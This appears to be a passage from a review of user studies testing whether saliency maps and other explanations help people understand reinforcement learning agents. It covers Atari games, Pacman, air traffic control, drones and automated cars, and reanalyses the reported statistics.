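Greydanus and colleagues wanted to know whether saliency maps can reveal an agent that scores well for the wrong reason, so they built one. They added "hint pixels" at the top of every frame, one for each possible action. The *overfit* agent learned to copy a strong expert agent from frames in which the pixel for the expert's action was lit, so it could choose that action from the hint pixels alone. The *control* agent learned the same way, but with random hint pixels, so it had to learn from the game itself.

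Both agents learned by imitation rather than by collecting reward, so they differ slightly from the other agents in this literature. Training stopped after three million frames, when all the agents played at least as well as the human baseline. The researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. This strengthens the design because viewers could not find the flaw simply by knowing the game.

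In the survey, 31 students at Oregon State University watched videos of an overfit agent and a control agent playing Breakout. They said which agent had the more robust strategy, then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again.

| Answer | Video alone | Video with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 11 students (35.5%) | 18 students (58.1%) |
| Overfit agent | 15 students (48.4%) | 8 students (25.8%) |
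| Can't tell | 5 students (16.1%) | 5 students (16.1%) |

Greydanus and colleagues report no significance test, and readers can't calculate one from the totals because the same students answered twice. The totals are consistent with seven students switching to the control agent and none switching away, which would give a p-value of about 0.016. They are also consistent with nine switching to it and two switching away, which would give about 0.065. Even with the maps, 13 of the 31 students did not pick the control agent.

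The students also answered a second question, about what visual information each agent mainly used. From the video alone, 21 students thought the overfit agent relied on the ball. With the maps, 21 named the hint pixels. Only 18 students chose the control agent as the more robust one, so at least three of the 21 who named the hint pixels saw what the overfit agent relied on without recognising it as a weakness.

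Everyone saw the maps after the plain videos, and no group watched the plain videos twice. Some of the change could therefore come from a second viewing, or from students guessing that the maps were supposed to change their minds. This is probably not the whole explanation, since students who switched generally said they did so because the overfit agent attended mainly to "the green dots".

The flaw was also unusually easy to see on a map. The hint pixels have no role in Breakout and sit apart from the ball, the paddle and the bricks, so a bright patch there looks wrong to anyone who knows the game. The Breakout agents that collapsed when the bricks changed colour in Beylier and colleagues' experiments would be a harder test, because their maps show a lot of saliency on the bricks, which most viewers would consider sensible. The survey used only one pair of agents, so it is fair evidence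 that a map can expose reliance on something that plainly doesn't belong in the game, but little evidence about subtler flaws.

### Choosing better clips, with and without maps

Huber, Weitz and colleagues ran a larger experiment that tested separately whether viewers learn from the situations on the screen and from the saliency maps laid over them. They trained three DQN agents on Pacman. The regular agent received the game's own score as its reward. The power pill agent received reward only for eating power pills (also called energy pills). The fear-ghosts agent received the normal score plus a penalty of 100 whenever a ghost caught it.

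Participants watched a short strategy summary of each agent, made of five clips from 10,000 recorded steps. Half of them saw clips chosen at random, which mostly show common situations. The other half saw clips chosen by an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which looks for moments when the choice of action matters. It scores the importance of a state as

$$I(s) = Q_{\text{best}}(s) - Q_{\text{second}}(s),$$

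the gap between the two highest Q-values. It then goes down the ranking and skips any state that looks too much like one already in the summary. Each chosen state appears with the ten steps before and after it, so that viewers can see what led up to the decision and what followed.

An earlier version of the algorithm used the gap between the best and the worst action. Huber and colleagues changed it because Pacman on the Atari has nine joystick actions, and two of their three agents almost never used some of them. The Q-values of these neglected actions can be arbitrarily low, which makes the worst action a poor reference point. With the new formula, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV will miss some critical moments, because "left" and "up-left" often do the same thing. If both are worth 10 and every other action is worth 2, the importance is zero, even though any other action would be much worse.

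Within each half, some participants saw the plain clips and others saw the same clips with relevance propagation maps in green. The four groups had 133 people in total, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. All participants first played the game and had to pass a quiz on its rules. The groups with maps also had to pass a quiz about the maps.

There were two main tasks. In one, participants watched a summary of each agent, described its strategy and chose up to three objects that mattered most to it. In the other, they saw two agents at a time and chose which one they would like to play on their behalf. They earned a bonus for choosing the agent with the higher game score, which was not visible in the videos. The researchers excluded people who had not properly watched the videos, 5 from the first task and 11 from the second.

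Huber and colleagues report some comparison results as the number correct out of three and others as a fraction. The table gives them all as fractions, where guessing would give 0.50. The object score is the total points for all three agents, and satisfaction is the average rating out of 5 for the first task.

| Clips | Saliency maps | Comparisons correct | Object score | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
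| Random | No | 0.54 | 1.5 | 3.17 |
| Random | Yes | 0.65 | 0.73 | 3.12 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 0.70 | 2.5 | 3.63 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 0.71 | 2.55 | 3.52 |

Without saliency maps, choosing better clips raised the comparison score from little better than guessing to 0.70 (p = 0.014) and the object score from 1.5 to 2.5 (p = 0.008). With maps, it raised the object score from 0.73 to 2.55 (p = 0.00003), but the smaller gain in the comparison score was not significant (p = 0.18).

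Adding maps had no significant effect on any of these scores. The most promising result was the rise from 0.54 to 0.65 in comparisons with random clips (p = 0.062). With the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, maps changed the comparison score by only 0.01. Judging from the published confidence intervals, the true effect there could be anywhere from a loss of 13 percentage points to a gain of 15. An experiment with about 31 people per group could reliably detect only gains of about 18 points or more, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

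The advantage of the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips is also based on few examples. The researchers divided ten different random summaries among the participants, but everyone in the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV groups saw the same five clips of a given agent, and some of those clips might have been especially revealing by luck. Luck is a less likely explanation because this way of choosing clips also did better in two earlier experiments, with 88 participants and simpler Pacman agents.

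Even the best groups got nearly three comparisons in ten wrong. *I Don't Think So*, a 2021 paper on comparing agents, suggests a reason. Two agents may behave alike in the states that matter most to both, so their summaries look alike even if one agent is much better overall. If the summaries show different situations, the viewer doesn't see what each agent would have done in the other's situations.

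### What a p-value of 0.965 can hide

When Huber and colleagues added saliency maps to random clips, the object score fell from 1.5 to 0.73. The p-value for this comparison is 0.965, but the tests appear to be one-sided. A one-sided test for improvement gives a p-value near 1 when the score drops sharply, so the high p-value doesn't show that the maps had no effect.

Huber and colleagues appear to have used one-sided tests. Their results table lists a direction for every test, such as maps better than no maps. For the object scores with and without better clips, they report a p-value of 0.008, which is close to the roughly 0.009 that the published test statistic gives in a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.017.

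A one-sided test for whether maps lowered the object score would therefore give a p-value of about 0.035, and a two-sided test about 0.07. The data favour harm over benefit, and the confidence intervals imply a true effect between a loss of 1.6 points and practically no change. But this is not firm evidence of harm, especially as it is one comparison among many and there was no such drop with the better clips.

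Saliency maps could have lowered scores by leading participants to choose extra objects. For the power pill agent, participants gained a point each for choosing Pacman and the power pills, and lost a point for any other object. Someone who chose both but also chose a ghost because the map highlighted it in green would score 1 instead of 2. Random clips often show nothing that reveals the agent's goal, so the green patches may have been what participants noticed most. Huber and colleagues did not test this explanation.

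The same correction, using a two-sided test, also weakens the results that favour maps. The p-value for comparisons with random clips rises from 0.062 to about 0.12.

### What the maps added to people's descriptions

The maps looked more useful when participants described the agents in their own words. An independent coder sorted their statements into groups, and the researchers scored each group as right, wrong or irrelevant for each agent. Among people who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, the average score was 1.50 without maps and 2.13 with them (p = 0.088).

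Huber and colleagues compare this with the tank experiment by Anderson and colleagues, where maps improved people's descriptions with a p-value of 0.086. The p-values are not directly comparable, because Anderson's is consistent with a two-sided test, and the two-sided equivalent for Huber and colleagues would be about 0.18. But the estimated effects are similar, at roughly a third of a standard deviation in each experiment. Similar estimates from studies with different games and kinds of map make a small benefit more believable than either study does alone.

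People who saw maps wrote more often that the agent paid attention to the area around Pacman, and this observation accounted for most of the improvement. People without maps knew that Pacman was important, probably because players have to watch it, but they didn't describe it as the agent's main source of information.

It is less certain that this observation was correct. Two of the researchers who had helped to train the agents wrote the model answers before the study, and they counted Pacman's position as the source of information for all three agents. But Huber and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet obtain the ground truth about an agent's reasoning. A participant who wrote about Pacman's surroundings had read the map as the researchers did, but the network may not have worked that way. That depends on how faithful the maps are, which is uncertain because their results in the randomisation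 check were mixed.

In their descriptions, people who saw the better clips more often identified the objects an agent was after, such as power pills or blue ghosts. In a shorter 2022 account of the study, Huber and colleagues describe the two kinds of explanation as complementary because maps show what information the agent attends to and summaries show its intentions.

### Unused maps and misread maps

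Participants had to justify their answers. Among those who saw maps, less than a third of the justifications in the first task mentioned the green highlighting, and even fewer did in the comparison task. Huber and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why they didn't find an effect. It also makes it harder to credit the maps with the rise from 0.54 to 0.65 in the comparison task, where people mentioned them least.

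Some people found the maps hard to follow. The green patches moved with the video, though viewers could pause it. One viewer complained that the green area needed to be bigger or more prominent. The researchers had already tried to make the maps easier to watch by using their selective argmax maps and blending each map into the next to reduce flicker. The tank experiment used still pictures, which may be one reason its participants could learn more from the maps.

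A more serious problem appeared in the pilot studies, where some participants thought an agent was good if its attention was spread over many parts of the screen. They inferred that it was considering more information, but it was attending to many places because it had not yet learned what was important. People who read maps this way will tend to choose the worse agent, and a clearer or more faithful map would not help them. One participant in the main study was unsure whether to prefer an agent that "looked" around the board or one that focused on a small area.

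Huber and colleagues noticed in the pilots that people familiar with deep learning interpreted the maps more easily. In the main study, 19 participants had taken an AI course or done research in AI, and 17 of them remained in the comparison task. Among those who watched the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, the four who also saw maps averaged 2.5 correct choices out of 3, and the five who didn't averaged 1.6. With so few people, chance could easily produce this difference, and the researchers treat it as an observation to follow up. It would fit their view that raw heatmaps are better suited to people who debug agents than to people who use them.

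*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) later paired the same summaries with reward bars like those in the tank experiment instead of saliency maps, and tested whether people could rank an agent's priorities.

### Identifying the agent's goal

Towers and colleagues tested most directly whether people can identify an agent's goal. For each question, participants saw a single Ms. Pacman frame with an explanation of the agent's decision and chose which of the four goals described earlier the agent was pursuing. Each of the 100 participants answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation, giving 400 answers per kind.

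Two of the explanations, a SARFA saliency map and a sentence that names the next action, concern only that action. The other two concern the future. One is a chart with a written summary of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps, and the other is a video of what the same agent did in a similar past situation.

The table gives the number of correct answers for each goal, out of about 100. Guessing would give 25.

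| Explanation | Eat dots | Eat energy pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip of a similar past situation | 41 | 69 | 58 | 45 | 53.0% |
| Expected rewards | 31 | 31 | 27 | 51 | 34.9% |
| Next action in words | 25 | 18 | 46 | 26 | 28.7% |
| SARFA map | 27 | 21 | 27 | 16 | 22.5% |

People answered least accurately with the saliency maps. If the 400 answers were independent, the 95% interval for accuracy would run from about 19% to 27%, which is compatible with guessing. Any benefit from the maps is therefore probably small, and no other experiment with agents' saliency maps provides such strong evidence against a benefit. Accuracy was also slightly lower than with a sentence naming the next action, although that difference is of borderline statistical significance.

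The clips, which show only the agent playing, worked far better. In the doctoral thesis *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, which covers the same experiment in more detail, Towers (2025) explains how the program found them. The program compressed the activity of the network's hidden layer to 16 numbers and used these to search 40,000 recorded frames for a similar situation. A t-SNE plot starts from the same kind of data, but here the program uses a nearby state to find a video that anyone can watch, so viewers don't have to interpret a cloud of points.

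Even with the clips, people confused agents whose different goals led to similar play. They mistook the dot-eating agent for one that ate energy pills and ghosts 46 times and identified it correctly 41 times. The reward charts worked well only for the life-losing agent, probably because it was the only one that expected negative rewards. A participant could spot the minus sign without understanding anything else about the agent.

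Towers developed both of the explanation methods that concern the future, and the task suits them because a goal unfolds over many steps. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, but a researcher who favoured saliency maps would probably have chosen a different task. The study also has no condition in which people saw the frame without any explanation, so the only estimate of how people would have scored without help is the score expected from random guessing.

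### Systematic misreading or guesswork

Towers and colleagues noticed that the most popular answer with saliency maps was wrong for all four agents. They concluded that people consistently mistook each goal for a different one. The full counts are in the thesis.

| Actual goal | Answered: eat dots | Energy pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | 27 | 30 | 22 | 23 |
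| Eat energy pills and ghosts | 25 | 21 | 33 | 20 |
| Survive | 23 | 33 | 27 | 16 |
| Lose a life | 37 | 22 | 25 | 16 |

These numbers don't show that people consistently misread the agents. If everyone guessed at random, the most common answer would be wrong for all four agents about a third of the time. A chi-squared test of whether the answers depended on the agent's goal gives a p-value of about 0.2, so people may have given much the same mix of answers whichever agent they saw.

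The most striking mistake was about the life-losing agent, which 37 people took for a dot-eater. But people were reluctant to choose "lose a life" for any agent, picking it in only 75 of the 400 answers. Given how often they chose each goal overall, about 28 people would be expected to call any agent a dot-eater. It is still plausible that viewers see a highlighted ghost and assume the agent will flee, as described at the beginning, but the experiment supports this only weakly, since a map that conveys nothing about the goal would produce similar counts.

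The participants' comments suggest confusion more than a shared misconception. One couldn't tell whether the highlighted areas were places to escape to or objects of interest. Another thought the heatmap showed "an average of all movements", which a SARFA map does not show. Several had trouble seeing the red areas.

### Confidence and accuracy

After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The table combines "confident" and "very confident".

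| Explanation | Answers given with confidence | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clip of a similar past situation | 68% | 57% |
| Next action in words | 55% | 28% |
| SARFA map | 47% | 24% |
| Expected rewards | 45% | 37% |

With saliency maps, people felt confident in nearly half of their answers, but only about a quarter of those were correct. Of the 45 answers they rated "very confident", 24.4% were correct. Accuracy was even lower, at 17.5%, when people felt unconfident or very unconfident, so a low rating was slightly informative, but a high rating didn't help in deciding whether to trust an answer.

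Participants' ratings of their own understanding were just as misleading. After the questions about saliency maps, 46 of the 100 participants said they had mostly or completely understood the agent's goal from the maps, but Towers reports that their accuracy was about 24%. Participants also rated the saliency maps higher than the reward charts for confidence, ease and understanding, although the charts led to more correct answers.

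Across all four explanations, the correlation between a person's average confidence and their accuracy was only 0.159. Towers and colleagues present this as further evidence that self-reports can't measure how well an explanation works. The conclusion is sound, but this correlation supports it less strongly than the figures above. Each person answered only 16 questions, so someone with a true accuracy of 35% would usually score between about 12% and 58% by luck. The participants' actual scores ranged from 6.3% to 56.3%. If most of the differences between their scores were due to luck, there was very little difference in ability for their confidence to reflect.

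Towers and colleagues list several things they would change. Some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, so the descriptions needed more work. Each person answered only four questions per explanation. The survey tested comprehension at the start but had no attention checks later, and participants sped up from about 30 seconds on the first question to about 15 on the last, according to the thesis. The agents also sometimes performed poorly on their own goals, which would make those goals harder to recognise.

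Careless answers would pull the scores for all four explanations towards 25%, so they can't explain why people scored so much higher with the clips than with the maps. Poor descriptions could explain it if the maps needed more explaining than the clips. The thesis gives one reason to doubt that training in AI alone would have solved this, which is that the 39 participants with prior experience of AI averaged 33.0% over all four explanations, while the other 61 averaged 36.2%. This doesn't rule out that experts read saliency maps better, because the figures combine all the explanations and "experience" could mean very little.

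### Whether goal identification is a fair test of a saliency map

A defender of saliency maps can reply that nobody designed them to reveal goals, and Towers and colleagues describe SARFA as explaining only the next action. Agents with different goals often have the same reason for the same move. When a ghost is to the right of a junction, an agent whose goal is to eat dots and one whose goal is to survive may both turn left to avoid it, and accurate maps for the two agents would then look the same. Towers and colleagues found that agents with different goals shared the best action in 9 of the study's 20 frames.

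This reply is a good defence of the method. The poor result for the sentence naming the next action supports it, since that sentence also explains only a single decision. But the reply also casts doubt on a common use of saliency maps, which is to work out an agent's strategy, as Greydanus and colleagues did with their Pong and Space Invaders agents. If one map can't show whether an agent's goal is to survive or to die, such interpretations need other evidence.

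The experiment can't show whether the maps lacked the necessary information or people failed to extract it. Researchers could find out by training a program to recognise the goal from the frame and the map, then testing it on new frames. If the program also scored about 25%, better instructions wouldn't help. If it scored well above that, and above a program given only the frame, the maps would contain information that the participants missed.

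Showing people how the highlighting changes during play, instead of a single map, may not be enough. Huber and colleagues' participants watched five clips per agent, and the maps still did not help them identify the differences between the agents' goals. Huber and colleagues suspect that their agents did not attend directly to the objects they were pursuing. If so, an accurate map of the power pill agent could highlight the area around Pacman and leave a distant power pill dark, even though that agent had been rewarded only for eating power pills.

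## Evidence from drones, vehicles and human-agent teams

An air traffic controller who gets advice from a learned agent has to accept, change or reject the advice, sometimes within seconds, and a bad choice can bring two aircraft too close together. Researchers have made saliency maps for agents that do this kind of work, and have tested explanations on people who work alongside an agent, but they have rarely done both in the same study.

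### An aircraft and a no-fly zone

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained a DQN to steer one simulated aircraft across a flat grid 40 nautical miles on each side. The aircraft starts at the top and has to reach a target at the bottom without entering a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At each step, the agent turns 5 degrees left or right, or keeps its heading.

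This agent receives six numbers rather than an image: the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance to the target and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. The saliency map is therefore a bar chart showing the gradient of the highest Q-value with respect to each number. In a sample flight of about 315 steps, the bars for the zone peaked as the aircraft passed it, and the bar for the target was the largest during the final approach. Mehmeti and colleagues conclude that the agent shifted its priority from safety to reaching its goal.

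The bars don't establish this. In the set-up described, the zone is always in the same place. If it never moved during training, the network could not learn the effect of moving it, and the gradient for the zone's coordinates shows only how the network happens to extrapolate. The agent could still avoid the zone by learning which aircraft positions are dangerous.

The aircraft's two coordinates also determine a third input, its distance to the target. Suppose the aircraft is straight up the grid from the target, and the gradient is 4 for its vertical coordinate and −4 for the distance. Both bars are tall, but moving the aircraft one mile farther up increases both inputs by one, so the effects cancel and the Q-value stays the same.

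The map comes from a simplified version of a realistic task. No controllers or other users took part, so whether it would help a controller is untested.

### Cooking with an agent

In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) tested 38 people who had to act alongside an agent. They played Overcooked-AI, a game in which the two players prepare food together in a cramped kitchen. One part of the agent, trained by reinforcement learning, picks a subtask such as fetching an onion, and another part carries it out.

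The explanations were short messages about the agent's current subtask, such as "I want to put onion in pot". One group read them on the screen, a second heard them, and a control group got none. The study used no saliency maps or t-SNE plots, and the messages described what the agent intended to do but not why, so the result isn't direct evidence against either kind of picture.

Over four 80-second sessions, the control group averaged 125 points and the group given explanations averaged 114 (p = 0.136). The reported spreads imply a 95% interval of about −25 to +4 points for the effect of explanations. The experiment was too small to show that the messages did harm, but a large benefit looks unlikely for these players, most of whom were experienced gamers.

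Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may still speed up learning. Scores rose by 11.2 points per session with audio, 8.0 with text and 5.4 with neither, although these differences were not significant either (p = 0.236). But if the groups ended at the same level, as the researchers say, the audio group must have started about 17 points behind the control group. The messages may have distracted people at first, and the faster improvement may be recovery from that distraction.

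In pilot tests, a continuous stream of messages overwhelmed people, so the researchers limited messages to moments that mattered for coordination, at least six seconds apart. Several people in the text group then didn't notice the messages until later sessions. The agent also sometimes changed its subtask halfway through, which made a message wrong soon after it appeared. A saliency map that refreshes with every frame would probably be more overwhelming and easier to miss than these messages, because it is harder to take in at a glance than a sentence.

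### Controllers judging an agent's advice

The closest match to the question is a diploma thesis, *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control* (Hamm, 2026). Hamm used SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, to make saliency maps showing which aircraft most influenced a reinforcement learning agent in a traffic simulator. Hamm also tested two other explanations: heatmaps of the action the agent would take in different states, and agents with readable rules that show whether they are following a route or evading another aircraft.

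The 26 participants came from industry and research. Hamm reports that understanding improved by 19–61%, depending on the task, and that trust rose by 0.22, apparently on a five-point scale. These figures are encouraging, but the study tested three kinds of explanation, so the gains can't be attributed to the saliency maps. The action heatmaps show directly what the agent would do elsewhere, which a saliency map does not. With 26 people answering one question each, an accuracy of 50% would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. The study measured understanding, trust and satisfaction, but not whether anyone controlled traffic better.

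*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, analyses how 32 professional air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden responded to advice about two simulated aircraft on a collision course. Some of the advice came from a Q-learning agent that tuned a conventional avoidance algorithm. Controllers saw the proposed heading alone, the heading with a diagram of safe and unsafe directions, or the heading with the diagram and a written reason. They had to choose whether to accept the advice, modify it or, in Sweden, reject it.

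The extra information had no significant overall effect, though responses tended to be less favourable with it. Westin and colleagues plausibly suggest that the diagram and the text showed how far apart the advice would keep the aircraft, so controllers who preferred a different distance could see that they disagreed. In one Italian scenario with the fullest explanation, controllers whose usual distance was close to the agent's typically left the separation unchanged, while the others typically changed it by 2.57 nautical miles.

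Acceptance is therefore a poor measure of an explanation. Suppose an agent gives good advice 95 times out of 100, and a controller accepts 90 of the good recommendations and 2 of the 5 bad ones. If an attractive map leads the controller to accept everything, total acceptance rises from 92 to 100, but the controller now accepts all 5 bad recommendations instead of 2. A useful explanation would increase acceptance of good advice without increasing acceptance of bad advice, and a study can detect this only if it includes some bad advice.

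*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (2025), by Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, showed controllers heatmaps of the route changes that a genetic algorithm had explored. These were not saliency maps, and the system did not use reinforcement learning. The algorithm searched for safe routes by selecting and recombining candidate solutions to improve them. The heatmaps coloured route changes green if they kept aircraft more than 7 nautical miles apart and red if they didn't. A controller could use them to check whether an aircraft could turn left instead of right.

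The 21 participants (11 experts and 10 students) worked with and without the heatmap in a simulator. The heatmap lowered a measure of mental workload based on brain activity and made people slightly more willing to use the tool (p = 0.048), but it didn't significantly change how much they thought the tool would improve their work (p = 0.62). In interviews, the experts ended up favouring the plain display. They worried that the heatmap would hide critical information and narrow their attention.

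Highlighting can help experts find a fault when they understand what the highlight means. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers thought aloud while they watched a rule-based agent and an optimisation-based agent direct simulated traffic. The display circled the aircraft that constrained each decision. When the rule-based agent marked an aircraft as a risk, the controllers objected that the gap was closing at only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing", and judged the agent too cautious.

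In the rule-based agent, a circle means the agent has identified a risk of two aircraft getting too close. A bright aircraft on a saliency map has no such fixed meaning, so a controller couldn't infer that risk from the highlight alone. Procter and colleagues found that seeing how an agent worked did not guarantee that controllers would trust it, and sometimes gave them good reason not to. These findings were preliminary and came from observation, without a comparison group.

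### A drone's heatmaps and its flights

A flight test can make an explanation method look better supported than it is. In *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation*, He, Nabil and Song (2020) used reinforcement learning in a simulator to train a drone to fly around obstacles. The drone's network receives a depth image, which records how far away things are, and numbers such as the drone's speed and the direction of its goal. It outputs forward, climbing and turning speeds.

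Their heatmap combines the pictures $A_k$ produced by the network's last convolutional layer, each of which responds to some visual pattern:

$$M_c = \sum_k \phi_{k,c} A_k.$$

The weight $\phi_{k,c}$ is the approximate Shapley value of pattern $k$ for command $c$, so each of the drone's three commands has its own map. In one example, the drone slowed, climbed and turned right, and the heatmap highlighted the left edge of a large stone. An accompanying written explanation covers the inputs that aren't images.

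All of these explanations are relative to a reference situation with no obstacles, in which the network outputs a forward speed of 3.71 metres per second and a slight right turn. So "slow down" means slower than 3.71 metres per second, not slower than the drone is flying now. He and colleagues give an example flight in which the explanation at the first step was "slow down", when the drone had presumably barely started moving. They intend these explanations for non-expert users, who would almost certainly misunderstand this one.

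They also flew a real drone outdoors, and it got around a large tree to reach a goal about 35 metres behind it. Before the flights, they retrained the network in a different simulator, fixed the drone's height and removed the climbing command. The published heatmaps come from the earlier network in simulation. The flights are therefore evidence that the retrained controller worked, but not that the heatmaps were faithful or that anyone understood them. The study included no tests with users.

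The real drone's commands oscillated as it avoided the tree, although they had been smooth in simulation. He et al. attribute this to differences between the simulator and the real world, including differences in the images. They don't report comparing heatmaps from the two settings, which might have shown whether the network was responding to something new in the real images. They also acknowledge that some of their explanations make no sense.

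*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) describes a study in which people judged explanations of drones' decisions, though not saliency maps. Online workers and seven people with flying experience watched videos of missions and answered questions about them, but did not have to take control.

### What a car detects and what it uses

The best-known saliency maps from real roads are those of PilotNet, a steering network from the chip company NVIDIA. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017) presents them partly as a way to create trust. PilotNet learned by copying human drivers' steering, not by reinforcement learning. NVIDIA reports that it kept its lane in road tests under a wide variety of conditions, but this doesn't show what people learned from the maps. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement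 Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making* (2024) examines the attention weights of a driving agent trained with reinforcement learning.

The term "saliency map" can also be misleading. *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles* (Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses "saliency mapping" to mean colouring every detected pedestrian and vehicle. The researchers tested this on people who took the role of remote assistants, who help automated cars that get stuck. They created the videos in a game engine, and the colours did not come from measuring what influenced a driving decision.

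The 114 participants watched videos of seven situations in which the car had stopped. Some saw the objects coloured, some saw boxes around them, some saw both, and some saw the plain video. On a five-point scale, people rated their understanding of the car and its predictability at 3.17 with colouring and 3.13 without. The 95% interval for the difference is roughly −0.2 to +0.3, so a large effect on these ratings is unlikely. However, the ratings are subjective, and participants did not have to get the car moving again.

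Complacency, the attitude that the automation needs little supervision, differed between the four groups (p = 0.042). It was highest with colouring, at 3.14 against 2.82 for the plain video, but no two groups differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. This is weak evidence of a serious risk that a display that marks every pedestrian correctly may convince people the car will also respond correctly to each of them.

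*Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning* (Colley, Rädler and Glimmann), another online study, with 216 people, found signs that people trusted automated cars too much. Participants who disliked a visualisation also thought less of the car's abilities. If people judge a car by its display, a polished heatmap could raise their trust in a car that drives badly.

A better test also gives the comparison group something to read. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), one group received concept-based explanations, while the other was told only that the car had learned from human demonstrations. After watching the car behave unusually, people rated how much they agreed with a mistaken account of its behaviour. This design tests whether an explanation corrects a specific error, and it would work equally well for saliency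 maps.

Some driving studies require participants to make decisions. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), people guide a simulated car through a city and choose at each junction whether to follow its advice, which the car explains with text, a decision tree or a feature-importance map. Such a task could show whether a feature-importance map helps people reject bad directions, though it covers only route advice in a simulator and not emergencies on real roads.

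### No field trial so far

A search of work on air traffic control, drones, driving and human-agent teams up to early December 2026 found no field trial that measured how well people understood a reinforcement learning agent with the help of saliency maps or t-SNE plots. It also found no user tests of t-SNE plots in these areas, even in a simulator. The search could have missed unpublished industry trials and studies that describe their maps in other terms.

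| Study | Reinforcement learning | Setting | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehmeti and colleagues | Yes | Simulator | No test with people |
| Hamm | Yes | Simulator | 26 people assessed three kinds of explanation |
| Fernandes and Sardinha | Yes | Game | 38 people cooked with the agent |
| Westin and colleagues | For some of the advice | Simulator | 32 controllers accepted or changed advice |
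| He and colleagues | Yes | Heatmaps in a simulator, flights outdoors | No test with people |
| Brandt and colleagues | No agent's decisions explained | Simulated video | 114 people watched and gave ratings |

One candidate for a trial is an agent from Project Bluebird, a British research programme on air traffic control. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes how the agent might one day advise a controller who supervises live traffic. The agent currently runs only in simulation, and its developers have not chosen a method of explanation.

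The agent's inputs are numbers such as the bearing, distance and vertical separation of nearby aircraft. To colour an aircraft on the radar screen, a program has to combine the scores for its inputs into one, and the colour depends on the method. If an aircraft's bearing adds 3 degrees to a turn and its distance subtracts 3, the scores sum to zero and the aircraft stays dark. Adding their absolute values gives 6 and makes it bright. The controller can't see from either colour that bearing and distance had opposite effects on the turn.

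Reading any explanation also takes attention away from the traffic, as *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* points out, and controllers often have only seconds to decide. In a simulated drone-monitoring task, *Enhancing Saliency Prediction in Monitoring Tasks* (2024) found that highlights drew people's gaze to the marked area significantly faster. But if an unfaithful map highlights the wrong aircraft, the controller may look there first and reach the real conflict too late.
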